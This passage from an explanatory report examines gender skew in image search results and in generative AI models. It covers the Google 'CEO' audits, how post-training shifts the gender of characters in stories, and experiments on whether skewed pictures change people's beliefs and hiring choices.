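| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't state gender | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

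The last figure is a lower bound, partly because many of those captions state the gender. Without the captions that do, it was 2.05 points. Even with similar captions that don't state gender, some amplification remained unexplained for all four prompts tested, especially two of them.

This is good evidence that the model mostly reproduced patterns in its data, but the output is just as skewed for the person using it. People do type short prompts, and someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman one time in ten, although a quarter of the engineers in the training pictures were women. The same explanation doesn't account for Zhao and colleagues' result, because their model labelled new photographs from the same source as its training data.

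*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated images of about 75 professions with American labour data and found a correlation of 0.87 between the percentages of men in each. The generators exaggerated men's dominance in stereotypically male jobs but did not significantly exaggerate women's dominance in stereotypically female ones.

A high correlation can also hide a large shift in one direction, because it mainly reflects the order of the occupations. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. Women were 92% of real hair stylists but 31% of those in one version's pictures, and 48% of real scientists but between 1% and 18% of the generated ones. The hair stylist result doesn't fit the definition of stereotype exaggeration, because the pictures leaned towards men in a job stereotyped as female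 and made the majority group a minority.

### Language models that write more women

Recent language models often skew toward women instead. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. Most lawyers in the stories were women, although the occupation is slightly male-leaning.

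For all ten models, the ranking of occupations from most male to most female matched people's stereotype ratings more closely than it matched the real workforce. Garg and colleagues had found a similar pattern in word embeddings.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra women come from post-training, the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They point to GPT-2 XL, an older model without such tuning, which gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. The comparison is weak because the newer models also differ in size and training data.

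*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) provides a better test because it follows one model, OLMo 3, through its training. The base model learns from a large body of text. Developers then tune it on example answers, next on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred, and finally on tasks where a program can check the result. At each stage, Gadhia and colleagues asked the model for stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of tuning, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Odds 3.14 times as high would turn a share of 50% into 76%, or 5% into 14%.

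The tuned models wrote about women more often than women's share of the workforce would predict, except in the most male-dominated jobs. But in their text, carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely.

The comparison between stages is uncertain because the base model needed a differently worded prompt, which could account for part of the first jump, and because the margins of error for the three stages overlap. In a preliminary check, the base model already produced a higher share of women than the workforce has in nearly all of the 84 occupations, so post-training can't be the whole explanation.

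The tuning data did not explain the shift either. In the example answers, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men.

One possible reason a model exaggerates an inequality is that later stages of training don't reward it for matching frequencies. Log loss heavily penalizes a model that never produces the rarer answer. When developers tune a model on preferred answers, there may be no such penalty, and the model can settle on whichever kind of answer scores best. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this effect in tests of ways to make models match a stated distribution. For one occupation, an untuned model assigned women a share of 8%, which fell to 0% after preference tuning. The same process could presumably push a share towards 100% if the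 preferred answers leaned that way.

### What is common and what is ideal

*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) raises another possibility, that a language model's answers mix a descriptive part, the statistical norm, with a prescriptive part, an ideal the model has also learned. Text about company boards, for instance, contains both reports of how many women sit on them and opinions about how many should.

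An earlier version of the work, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), asked GPT-4 for the average amount of various things, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. For daily hours of television, GPT-4 gave 3.36 as the average, 1.85 as the ideal and 3.25 as the first number. The first number was on the ideal side of the average in 24 of 36 categories, compared with about 18 expected by chance (p = 0.033).

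This experiment is less convincing than it looks, because most of the first numbers were close to 3 regardless of the question. For example, GPT-4 gave 2,400 as the average number of calories in a day, but its first number was 3.7. A model that tended to answer "about 3" would land on the ideal side of the average whenever the average was well above 3 and the ideal was lower, as in many categories.

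A second experiment avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave the model 100 people's weekly hours, in one version centred on 45. They attached grades that rewarded either more hours or fewer, and omitted the grades in a control condition. The model estimated the average accurately in every condition, but the first number it gave shifted towards the hours with better grades. Because the researchers set both the distribution and the ideal, this is much stronger evidence that a value judgment can move a sample away from the average.

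Neither experiment involved gender. The same mixing could plausibly contribute to the large number of women in generated stories, but that would need its own test. If it does contribute, a model could depart from the historical pattern even if no one chose a target share of women.

### When output becomes training data

Suresh and Guttag describe machine learning as a cycle in which decisions influenced by a model change the world that the next dataset records, but they don't measure how strong this effect is. Loan approvals can feed back in this way. Generated text can feed back more directly, because developers can train new models on it.

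Training a model on another model's output may not always deepen the original skew. Developers tuned OLMo 7B Instruct partly on "distilled" preference data, which is derived from another model's output. Thaler and colleagues found that this version wrote about more women than the base model did, although the stereotyped associations persisted. They did not separate the effect of the distilled data from the rest of the tuning, and the result covers only one round of reuse, so it may not hold over many.

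## Did image search for "CEO" ever match the real share of women?

Women made up about 11% of the people in Google's image results for "CEO" in 2013, and audits in 2018 found a similar share. At the time, women were more than a quarter of American chief executives but only about 5% of those in the Fortune 500. By 2022 the results for "CEO" seemed to match the national figure, but adding "United States" to the search produced a page of almost all men.

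### Which chief executives?

The 5% in Suresh and Guttag's question covers only the Fortune 500. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts everyone employed as a chief executive, including the heads of much smaller organizations. Women make up 28% of that group, according to *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*, a Pew Research Center report (Lam, Broderick and colleagues, 2018).

More recent figures also depend on the list. In *A record 34 women now run Fortune Global 500 companies*, Hinchliffe (2026) counted 55 women running Fortune 500 companies in June 2026 and 34 running companies on the Global 500, which ranks the world's largest companies. In *Female CEOs run 8.6% of companies on the Fortune 500 Europe*, Hinchliffe (2026) reported that 43 companies on the European list had a female chief executive.

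| Population of chief executives | Year | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| All employers in the US | 2017 | 28% |
| Fortune 500 | 2018 | 4.8% |
| Fortune 500 | 2026 | 11% |
| Fortune 500 Europe | 2026 | 8.6% |
| Global 500 | 2026 | 6.8% |

Part of the difference comes from company size. The smallest company on the Global 500 had revenue of $33 billion, while $7.47 billion was enough for the Fortune 500, and women tend to run the smaller companies on these lists. In Europe they led 9 of the top 100 companies but only 2 of the top 50, so even within one ranking the share depends on how many companies are counted.

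Any of these numbers could be "the real share". The word "CEO" doesn't specify a large company, which favours the labour statistics, but many people who type it probably have a large company in mind. Most of the researchers who audited image search used the labour statistics, which conveniently cover hundreds of occupations in the same way. None of the American figures is an obvious standard for a search engine used worldwide.

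### Google's results in 2013

Research on this question largely begins with *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, a 2015 paper by Kay, Matuszek and Munson. They took occupations from labour statistics and downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each in late July 2013. Three paid online workers labelled every picture as showing men, women or both.

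The team then dropped occupations whose pictures would have given a misleading count. Searches for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines, and many pictures for "hairdresser" also showed a client. For "firefighter", the workers often disagreed about the gender of dark silhouettes in uniform. That left 45 occupations.

Women were 11% of the people pictured in image search results for "CEO", compared with 27% of American chief executives in the 2012 labour statistics, according to the University of Washington's summary of the research. They were 25% of the authors in the pictures but 56% of real authors. Women were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 64% in the pictures and 50% in the workforce. For nearly half the occupations, including engineers and pharmacists, the two figures were within five percentage points of each other.

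Across all 45 occupations, Kay and colleagues estimated that a job with 50% women would have about 45% women in its pictures. Their model gives a slightly lower figure. It multiplies the odds of seeing a woman by 0.77, which turns 50% into 43.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 38.9% to 48.2%. The same reduction in odds would turn 27% into about 22%, which is twice what Google showed for "CEO", so the most famous example was one of the more extreme ones.

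The search results also showed some stereotype exaggeration, meaning that occupations dominated by one gender looked even more lopsided in the pictures. A statistical model that included this effect fitted the results better than one without it, but the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.06). The exaggeration adds to the general shortage of women in pictures of male-dominated occupations and roughly cancels it out in pictures of female-dominated ones.

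Search results can also include the right number of women and still depict them badly. In a second study, the same team asked workers to rate up to eight pictures of men and eight of women from each occupation on adjectives such as "competent", "trustworthy" and "provocative". The workers rated pictures of people from an occupation's majority gender as more professional and competent, and less inappropriate. The researchers named this the "sexy construction worker problem", because many pictures of female construction workers showed models in skimpy costumes.

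Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't prove the pictures themselves were worse. The workers may have judged an ordinary picture of a female builder more harshly because it went against their expectations, and the pictures may also have been worse.

Reporters who tried the CEO search also found odd results. PCWorld's *The first woman CEO to appear in a Google Images search is* (2015) reported that the first woman was a Barbie doll in a business suit, far down the page. Fast Company's *Why is it still so hard to find women CEOs on Google* (2018) reported that one of the women in the results was the actor Gal Gadot, who wasn't a CEO. If 11 of 100 pictures showed women, one actor would account for about 9% of those women.

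### Five years later

Pew's researchers repeated the exercise on a larger scale between July and September 2018. They began with 239 jobs and kept the 105 whose results mostly showed people doing the work, which gave them more than 10,000 images. They trained a program to classify faces as male or female instead of paying people to label every image.

Women were 10% of the people in the image results for "chief executive", compared with 28% of chief executives in the labour statistics. For "general manager" the figures were 15% and 34%. Over all 105 jobs, women were 40% of the people in the pictures and 46% of the workforce. Lam and colleagues found that a few jobs accounted for much of the difference. In the ten jobs with the largest gaps, women's share of the pictures was on average 33 percentage points below their share of the job. In the other 50 jobs where women were under-represented,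 the average gap was 12 points.

Fast Company reported that the company AdView ran a comparison in the same year and got almost the same result for "CEO". Women made up 11% of the people in the pictures and 28% of CEOs in the labour statistics. Their share of the pictures had therefore barely changed since 2013, though it was about twice their share of Fortune 500 CEOs.

Kay and colleagues found that image search exaggerated gender stereotypes, but Pew's results suggest the opposite. One gender made up at least 80% of the workers in 38% of the 105 jobs, but at least 80% of the people pictured in only 21% of the searches. For example, women were 2% of plumbers but 9% of the people in pictures of plumbers.

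Some of this extra diversity may come from the method. The program disagreed with human labellers on 12% of a sample of real search images. If it mistook 7% of men for women, a set of pictures with 2% women would appear to have about 9%. Pew also counted every person in a picture separately, so a female customer next to a male plumber would raise the share of women. These problems would not explain the low share of women in pictures of chief executives, because mistaking men for women would mean that the true share in those pictures was even lower than 10%.

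Women also appeared further down the page. The first woman was in position 3.7 on average and the first man in position 2.0. This is partly because there were fewer women. If 100 pictures, 10 of them of women, were put in random order, the first woman would appear around ninth on average. In a separate analysis of 18 countries, the first woman in searches for "CEO" was in about 16th place. Pew did not have comparable workforce data for all those countries, so it could not tell whether the results under-represented women there. It also searched for the masculine form of a job title in languages where that form is the generic one, which may have brought up more men.

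Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, compared image results with the American workforce of 2020. They estimated that image results for an occupation with 50% women would show 42% women. That figure is well within Kay and colleagues' margin of error, and Metaxa's team concluded that there had been little improvement.

They also measured race, which the earlier audits had not. In an occupation where 22% of workers were people of colour, the same share as in the whole American workforce, only 16% of the people pictured were. Their share of the pictures was therefore 73% of their share of the job, a larger shortfall than for women, whose figure was 84%.

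### Did Google change its results?

In January 2019, Suresh and Guttag wrote that Google had recently raised the share of women in its "CEO" results, but they cited no source. The two audits from 2018 had found shares of only 10% and 11%, so any large change must have come very late in the year, or been too brief or too narrow to show up in the audits.

Later accounts make stronger claims but are no better documented. *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, a 2022 paper by Feng and Shah, says Google acted "quickly" after Kay and colleagues' paper attracted attention. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 figures. The University of Washington's article about Feng and Shah's research says Google "has claimed to have fixed this issue", but neither account quotes or cites an announcement by the company. When Fast Company asked Google about AdView's figures in 2018, a spokesperson gave no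 on-the-record statement.

It is reasonably clear that the results had changed by 2022, but not why. Google's engineers may have adjusted them on purpose, but the pictures on the web were also changing. In 2014, for example, the photo agency Getty Images and the women's organization LeanIn.Org started a collection of stock photographs that showed working women in less stereotyped ways. If many websites used such pictures to illustrate articles about chief executives, the search results could have shifted without Google setting a target for the share of women.

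### "CEO" and "CEO United States"

Feng and Shah tested whether the improvement went beyond one well-known search. They chose ten occupations that Kay and colleagues had examined and searched for each with and without "United States" added. They collected up to 200 images per search from Google, Baidu in China, Naver in South Korea and Yandex in Russia. Software identified the gender of the people in the images, but human workers did this for searches where the software found faces in fewer than half of the images.

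According to the University of Washington, the share of women in Google's results for "CEO" by then matched the current statistics. But "CEO United States" returned almost all men, and "CEO UK" returned only men on the part of the page that Feng and Shah reproduce. They also checked Bing for this example and found the same pattern. Adding the country changed the share of women on all four main search engines, most visibly among the first 50 images. "CEO" and "chief executive officer" also gave different shares, although the gap was smaller lower in the results.

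Shah called the usual repair a "whack-a-mole" approach, in which a company fixes one search at a time. The evidence fits that description, since a general correction should also have worked when the search was reworded but the occupation stayed the same.

Another explanation is that the two searches draw on different groups of people. "CEO" on its own may mostly return stock photographs of models in suits. Adding a country may bring up news pictures of real executives. Those executives tend to run the largest companies, where a much smaller share of chief executives are women. In that case, the results for "CEO United States" could be closer to the real share of women among Fortune 500 chief executives than the results for "CEO" alone, which looked fixed. Feng and Shah compared both searches with the national labour statistics, so their results can't rule this out.

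Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, found that wording also affected the results of searches unrelated to jobs. They searched for "person" and "intelligent person" on Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex, from three locations and in two rounds. Adding "intelligent" brought up more men on at least three of the engines. The pictures of men also tended to focus on the face, while those of women showed more of the body. Since intelligence is not an occupation, no workforce statistic could explain the extra men.

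As a remedy, Feng and Shah proposed re-ranking, or changing the order of the pictures after the search engine has scored their relevance. One method shuffles the pictures at random, another shuffles them but tends to leave the most relevant ones in place, and a third repeatedly moves up a picture of whichever gender is below its real share.

Feng and Shah scored each set of results by its distance from the workforce figures, with zero as a perfect match. For "CEO United States", the method that used the real shares cut the score from 0.172 to 0.021, while the strongest random shuffling cut it only to 0.144. For "truck driver United States", where the results were already fairly close, shuffling made the match worse. The successful method works only if someone supplies the correct share, and Feng and Shah supplied the current one. It would therefore correct a page that misrepresents the workforce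 but would not change the workforce's inequality.

### What people really search for

Few people search for pictures of chief executives. In *Perceptions in Pixels*, Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) instead studied image searches that people had made for their own purposes. They collected 54,070 different queries that 643 Americans had allowed their browsers to record in late 2020, and ran them again on Google and Bing in August 2022.

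Only 1,481 of the queries, about 3%, were open-ended searches for people, with no name, gender or race specified. More than 30% of these were about fashion. The team sampled 220 and had workers label the people in the top 15 results. Women slightly outnumbered men on both search engines, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The even total offers only limited reassurance about gender, because it can hide opposite skews in individual categories, and the estimates for those categories were very uncertain. Women made up somewhere between 19% and 48% of the people in sports pictures, and between 46% and 83% in fashion pictures. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no category differed reliably from women's share of the American population.

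Gleason and colleagues found much clearer skews in skin tone and age. About two-thirds of the images showed people with one of the three lightest tones on a ten-point scale. Nobody has measured how the American population is distributed on that scale, so they compared the average tone with the scale's midpoint. The midpoint is not a base rate, so it is hard to tell how far the images depart from the population. Population data do exist for age. More than 80% of the images showed people who looked 40 or younger, while the median age in the United States is about 39.

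### Younger women and older men

Online images can also distort age and gender together. A 2024 study led by Douglas Guilbeault compared online images with text and census data and found that gender bias was more common in the images. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) then compared the apparent ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men on all of these sites.

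American census data since 2009 show no clear difference in age between women and men in the workforce, and workers have not been younger in occupations with more women. The census data do not give age by gender for each occupation, so the researchers compared whole industries instead. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google's pictures showed the men as older.

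The team knew the true ages of some celebrities in the data. Among them, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in the IMDb images and 5.35 years younger in a set of Google images. This rules out the explanation that women only looked younger because of make-up and filters. However, these pictures are accurate records of the celebrities. The skew comes from the ages at which women and men become famous or get photographed, so a search engine that showed every celebrity fairly would reproduce it.

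The age gap was also larger in occupations with higher status and pay, which would include chief executives. The correlations were weak, at about 0.1, so we can infer little from them about any particular job.

Guilbeault and colleagues found the same association in language models. In June 2024 they asked ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, to write résumés for 54 occupations. In the main test they supplied 16 female and 16 male names, chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age, and had the model write 20 résumés for every combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 in total. On average, the applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

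Next, they asked ChatGPT to score these and several thousand other résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and each year of age helped men by about 0.04 points more than women, or roughly one point over 30 years. That difference is small, though it could matter if an employer interviewed only the top few out of hundreds of applicants. Young women scored higher than young men, so the model did not simply prefer men.

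### How much of the CEO example is historical bias?

Historical bias explains only part of the skew in the CEO example, because the pictures showed a smaller share of women than the workforce had. Women made up 10% of Pew's image results for "chief executive" but 28% of American chief executives. Compared with an even split between women and men, the results were 40 percentage points short. The workforce accounts for 22 of those points, and the other 18 arose somewhere between the workforce and the results page.

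The 22 points are historical bias, while the 18 points are closest to representation bias, a fault in the record that more representative pictures could remove.

Compared with the Fortune 500, Google already showed more women than an accurate sample would have. Women were 5% of the CEOs at those companies and about 10% of the people on the page. The choice of comparison also matters in newer work on other occupations. Research published in 2026 on Google image searches about politics in several countries found that women were well below half of the people shown. But women also hold fewer than half the seats in most parliaments, so the same page can be far from women's share of the population and close to their share of the legislature.

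It is harder to tell how much of the 18 points comes from the pictures on the web and how much from the way Google ranks them. Kay and colleagues left the question open in 2015, noting that a search engine with no preference for men would still return too many of them if websites mostly used men to illustrate a job. Lam and colleagues could not inspect Google's ranking either. They noted that if users click on pictures of men more often, the system may treat those pictures as more relevant and move them up.

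Feng and Shah's results for "CEO" and "chief executive officer" differed most near the top and became more alike further down, which suggests that ranking mattered as well as the supply of pictures. A proper test would need the full set of pictures that Google could have shown, which only Google has.

Suresh and Guttag asked what a page of results should show, and that question doesn't depend on what Google was showing at the time. Mehrabi and colleagues' claim that the results reflected reality does not hold, whether reality means the Fortune 500 or the labour statistics.

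## Do skewed search results change what people believe and do?

Skewed image search results change what people believe about an occupation, at least for a few minutes. The change is small for familiar jobs and much larger for jobs that people know almost nothing about. The evidence that these beliefs then affect choices is weaker and comes mostly from hypothetical hiring decisions. The claim that these images help keep the workforce unequal is still an inference.

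The case for showing a higher share of women in image results than in the occupation itself often relies on the assumption that pictures shape beliefs about who does a job, that those beliefs affect which careers people try and whom they hire, and that those choices keep the workforce unequal. If any of these effects is weak, changing the pictures won't do much to change the workforce, although a demeaning picture could still be objectionable in itself.

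George Gerbner and others developed cultivation theory, which predicts that long exposure to television's version of the world affects what people believe about the real one. Kay and colleagues applied the idea to image search and tested a short-term version of it.

### How far one page moves an estimate

Kay's team recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them what percentage of the people in various occupations were women. To disguise the purpose, they also asked about each job's prestige, its typical education and whether it was growing. Two weeks later, the team showed the same people a page of eight pictures for each occupation, with a share of women the team had chosen, and immediately repeated the questions. The two-week gap came before the pictures, so it doesn't show how long any effect lasts.

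The first estimates were already fairly accurate. The real shares accounted for about 72% of the variation in them (R² = 0.717). The team then fitted a model that predicted the second estimate from the first one and from the pictures. In percentage points, it was roughly:

later estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × share of women shown

The researchers summarize this as a shift of about 7%. The 0.07 is the weight of the pictures, so the average estimate would rise by seven percentage points only if the page switched from all men to all women. Moving from the 11% women that Google showed for "CEO" in 2013 to an even split would raise it by 2.7 points, with a margin of error from about 1 to 5 points. The paper doesn't state how many people took part, but the effect was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

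*Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, a 2024 paper, reports a separate experiment that found a shift of similar size with other media. Participants guessed what percentage of employees in American banking are men. The average guess was 65.9% in the baseline group, 61.1% after inclusive content and 68.8% after non-inclusive content. The drop is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0002), but the rise might be (p = 0.07).

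### Jobs that few people know

The effect is much larger when people have no earlier estimate to rely on. For *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) created fake pages of Google results for chandlers (candle makers), drapers (cloth sellers), perukers (wig makers) and lapidaries (gem cutters). In their first experiment, 130 Americans saw pages with 90% men for some of these jobs and pages with equal numbers of men and women for others.

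Before seeing any pictures, most participants guessed that a man was more likely than a woman to do each job. Afterwards, 31% of answers named a woman when the page had shown 90% men, compared with 58% when it had shown an even split. A 40-point rise in the share of women pictured therefore came with a 27-point rise in the share of answers naming a woman. Kay and colleagues' formula would predict a rise of only 2.8 points in the estimated share of women for the same change in the pictures.

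Part of this difference comes from how the question was asked. Vlasceanu and Amodio made people choose between "a man" and "a woman", so someone whose belief moved from 45% women to 55% would switch answers, but would move only ten points on a percentage scale.

The rest probably comes from unfamiliarity. Someone who knows nothing about perukers can sensibly treat a page of search results as evidence, and will form a mistaken belief only if the page is misleading. Most adults already have some idea of who runs companies, so Kay and colleagues' small effect is probably the better guide to the CEO example. Children may know as little about chief executives as adults know about perukers, but these experiments used online panels of adults.

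Vlasceanu and Amodio ran two more experiments, with 137 and 128 people, in which some pages showed 70% women. Those pages made people more likely to name a woman, so the effect works in both directions.

The researchers had calculated that 128 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. Their samples were therefore large enough to detect the effects they found, but would be too small to detect a much subtler one, such as a slight change in people's views of a familiar job.

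### Searching for pictures instead of text

The researchers chose what people saw in both of those designs, but in *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had people use the real Google. They recruited 450 Americans through the survey platform Prolific, matched to the national population by sex, age and ethnicity, and 423 finished the task. Each person worked through 22 occupations from a list of 54 that included "chief executive officer".

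One group searched Google Images for each occupation and uploaded a picture. A second group searched Google News and uploaded a written description, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated an occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The main outcome was how far the rating was from 0, so −0.5 and 0.5 both counted as 0.5.

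The people who searched for pictures gave ratings on average 0.06 stronger than those of either other group (p < 0.001). Reading news descriptions made no detectable difference compared with the control group. Without the control group, one couldn't tell whether pictures had strengthened the associations or text had weakened them.

An average effect of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 is small. It would correspond to three percentage points if people used the scale to report workforce shares, though they may not have. The effect for individual jobs could be much larger. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

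Pictures may have had more influence because they nearly always reveal a person's gender, whereas a sentence about a doctor often doesn't. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because when Guilbeault and colleagues compared only uploads that revealed gender, the average strength was still higher for pictures (0.41) than for text (0.35). That comparison is less reliable than the main one, since people chose their own uploads and those with strong views may have chosen differently. Guilbeault told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the exact mechanism "is hard to pinpoint".

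The same team had found the main result in an earlier study with a nearly identical design but no control group. That makes a fluke less likely, though replication by other researchers would be stronger evidence. Together with Kay's and Vlasceanu's experiments, the two studies make the first link, from pictures to beliefs, the best supported of the three.

### Do small effects last and add up?

There is little evidence on how long these effects last. Guilbeault and colleagues gave their participants an Implicit Association Test right after the searches and again three days later. The test measured how readily they paired men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group initially scored 0.11 higher than the control group (p = 0.005), and was the only group that still differed from the control group after three days.

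The researchers call these results only "suggestive". Scores on the test were less stable across their studies than people's stated ratings, and the first difference between the picture and text groups could have been chance (p = 0.09). The test also doesn't measure beliefs about chief executives.

Cultivation theory predicts that repeated exposure matters more than any single page. Suppose each page closed 7% of the gap between what a person believed and what the page showed. If none of the change faded, ten pages would close about half of the gap. If the person's belief returned to its starting point before each new search, ten pages would have no more effect than one. Kay and colleagues suggest that long exposure could move beliefs further, but their experiment can't show whether the effects accumulate or fade between searches.

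Accumulation also requires people to keep seeing such pages. The real image searches that Gleason and colleagues collected included just over two different open-ended queries for people per participant. Searches for occupations alone seem unlikely to have the kind of steady influence that Gerbner attributed to television.

People also see pictures of workers in many other places, and search engines now show images among ordinary text results. Guilbeault's team found the same skews on Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. If seeing such pictures repeatedly does change beliefs, correcting Google's image results for "CEO" would remove only a small part of the cause.

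### From beliefs to hiring

Vlasceanu and Amodio also tested whether the pictures affected a hiring decision. After viewing the pages, participants saw photographs of two applicants, a man and a woman, and chose one for the job. They were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman after a page with equal numbers of men and women than after a page with 90% men. In the last of the three experiments, which compared pages with 70% women to pages with 10% women, the difference was 33 points.

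They then estimated that about two-thirds of the first effect (95% confidence interval 47% to 92%) passed through people's beliefs about who typically does the job. That fits the causal chain well, but the analysis assumes that nothing else influenced both the belief and the choice. Randomization doesn't guarantee this, because the researchers randomly assigned only the pictures. A participant who had just said that perukers are usually men might also have picked the man to be consistent.

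Participants also knew almost nothing about the job, and the photographs were their only information about the applicants. An employer normally sees work histories, holds interviews and bears the consequences of a bad choice. The 25-point result therefore shows that a belief about who does a job can influence a decision when other information is missing. A board appointing a chief executive is rarely in that position, though someone skimming hundreds of applications for a junior post may be closer to it.

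The later experiment on age, in Guilbeault and colleagues' 2025 paper, had 459 participants and used the same list of 54 familiar occupations. One group searched for a picture of each occupation, recorded the gender of the person in it and estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group again searched for unrelated things.

For the same occupation, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.46 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man. Compared with the control group, however, the estimates were 1.75 years lower after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after a picture of a man. This implies a gap of only 2.4 years, so the size of the effect is unclear.

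It's also hard to be sure the pictures caused the gap, because participants chose their own. Someone who already thought of a job as young and female may have chosen a picture of a woman for that reason. The team therefore used the control group, who saw no pictures of the jobs, as a baseline. In that group, people who thought an occupation was mostly female estimated its average age as 2.15 years lower than people who thought it was mostly male. The corresponding gap in the picture group was 0.84 years wider (p = 0.007), and that difference is a more cautious estimate of the pictures' effect.

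The paper's abstract also says that searching for images amplifies bias in "hiring preferences", but the main text offers weaker evidence for this. Control participants, who hadn't searched for images of the occupations, gave lower ideal hiring ages for occupations they associated with women, with a correlation of 0.58. This shows that beliefs about gender and age are related when people think about hiring, but it can't show that images changed anyone's preferences.

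Generative AI raises the same questions, and researchers have started to run hiring experiments on it. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) includes one with 570 participants. The paper is about bias based on looks, so it doesn't directly test whether generated pictures change beliefs about women's share of an occupation.

### From beliefs to careers

Pictures could also affect potential applicants. A student who sees only men on a page about engineering might correctly conclude that most engineers are men and, perhaps wrongly, that she wouldn't fit in. Her belief about fitting in could influence her career even if her belief about how many engineers are men did not change.

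In the second study of *An Image of Society*, Metaxa's team showed people search results for an occupation with different proportions of women and people of colour, then asked for their impressions of the occupation and whether they would feel they belonged in it. Both proportions affected the responses, and so did the viewer's race and gender. The same page can therefore affect people differently, which an average across all viewers may hide.

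This fits with a 2007 experiment that the team cites, in which Mary Murphy, Claude Steele and James Gross showed science and engineering students a video advertising a conference. Women who saw three men for every woman in the video reported less interest and a weaker sense of belonging than women who saw equal numbers.

A sense of belonging plausibly influences career choice, but people can feel out of place in a field and enter it anyway, or feel welcome and choose something better paid. To establish whether skewed search results affect careers, researchers would have to measure what people later studied or applied for.

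### People choose pictures that fit

People's beliefs also affect which pictures they choose, which may help keep search results skewed. Kay and colleagues tested this by making up to seven versions of the results for each occupation. Some showed only men or only women, some were evenly split, and others matched or reversed the proportions of men and women in Google's results or the workforce. Each participant saw one version per occupation, chose a picture for an imaginary business presentation and rated the page from 1 to 5.

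People tended to choose a picture of someone from the occupation's majority gender. In the team's model, the odds of a picture being chosen were roughly twice as high if the person's gender made up 90% of the occupation rather than 10%, after adjusting for how professional, competent and attractive the people in the pictures looked.

The ratings followed the same pattern. People gave higher ratings to pages with more men for male-dominated occupations and to pages with more women for female-dominated ones. They had no general preference for either gender, and the responses of male and female participants did not differ detectably.

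A preference like this could sustain a loop in which people who write blogs or make slides choose the pictures that look right to them, search engines find those pictures, and the next person sees them. Guilbeault and colleagues found that personal blogs were the most common source of the Google images they examined, ahead of business, news and stock photo sites. The loop is plausible, but Kay's experiment tested only the first step, using an imaginary presentation.

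It also complicates the results of experiments in which people choose their own pictures. In Guilbeault's 2024 experiment, the gender of the uploaded pictures and descriptions correlated closely (0.79) with the gender ratings of the same occupations. Some of that correlation probably arose because people uploaded what they already expected. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups doesn't have this problem, so the increase of 0.06, though much less striking, is better evidence of cause and effect.

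### From choices to the workforce

For the last link to hold, many small choices would have to add up to a workforce more unequal than it would otherwise be. Vlasceanu and Amodio provide some relevant evidence from outside the laboratory. In August 2021, they had assistants search Google Images for "person" in the main local language of 37 countries and count the men and women in the first 100 results. They did the same for 52 countries that November. They then compared the counts with a World Economic Forum index of women's position in work, education, health and politics.

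Search results showed more men in countries with more gender inequality. The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries. About 90% of the people shown were men in Hungary and Turkey, compared with about 50% in Iceland and Finland. In Belgium, about 70% were women. The results were not very stable, since the correlation between the two rounds was only 0.60 for countries measured both times.

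This is reasonable evidence that unequal societies tend to have unequal search results, as expected if the results draw on pictures those societies produce. It doesn't show that the results make a society unequal. Something else, such as which websites exist in each language, could also explain the correlation.

Vlasceanu and Amodio say their findings suggest a cycle in which inequality shapes search results and the results shape decisions that reinforce inequality. They have evidence that inequality shapes search results, but their evidence that the results affect decisions comes from single sittings in which participants made hypothetical hiring choices, such as whom to hire as a peruker (wigmaker). Any effect of search images on who becomes a chief executive would also be much less direct, because people usually reach that job after decades of education, jobs and promotions, with many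 stronger influences along the way.

Very small effects can still matter if they reach many people, all push in the same direction and persist. Researchers could test this in a field experiment by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that randomly varied the share of women in their image results, then comparing the groups' beliefs and job applications after a year. Because people seem to search for occupations so rarely, the study would need very many volunteers or would also have to change the pictures on other websites.

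## Should search results show the world as it is or as it should be?

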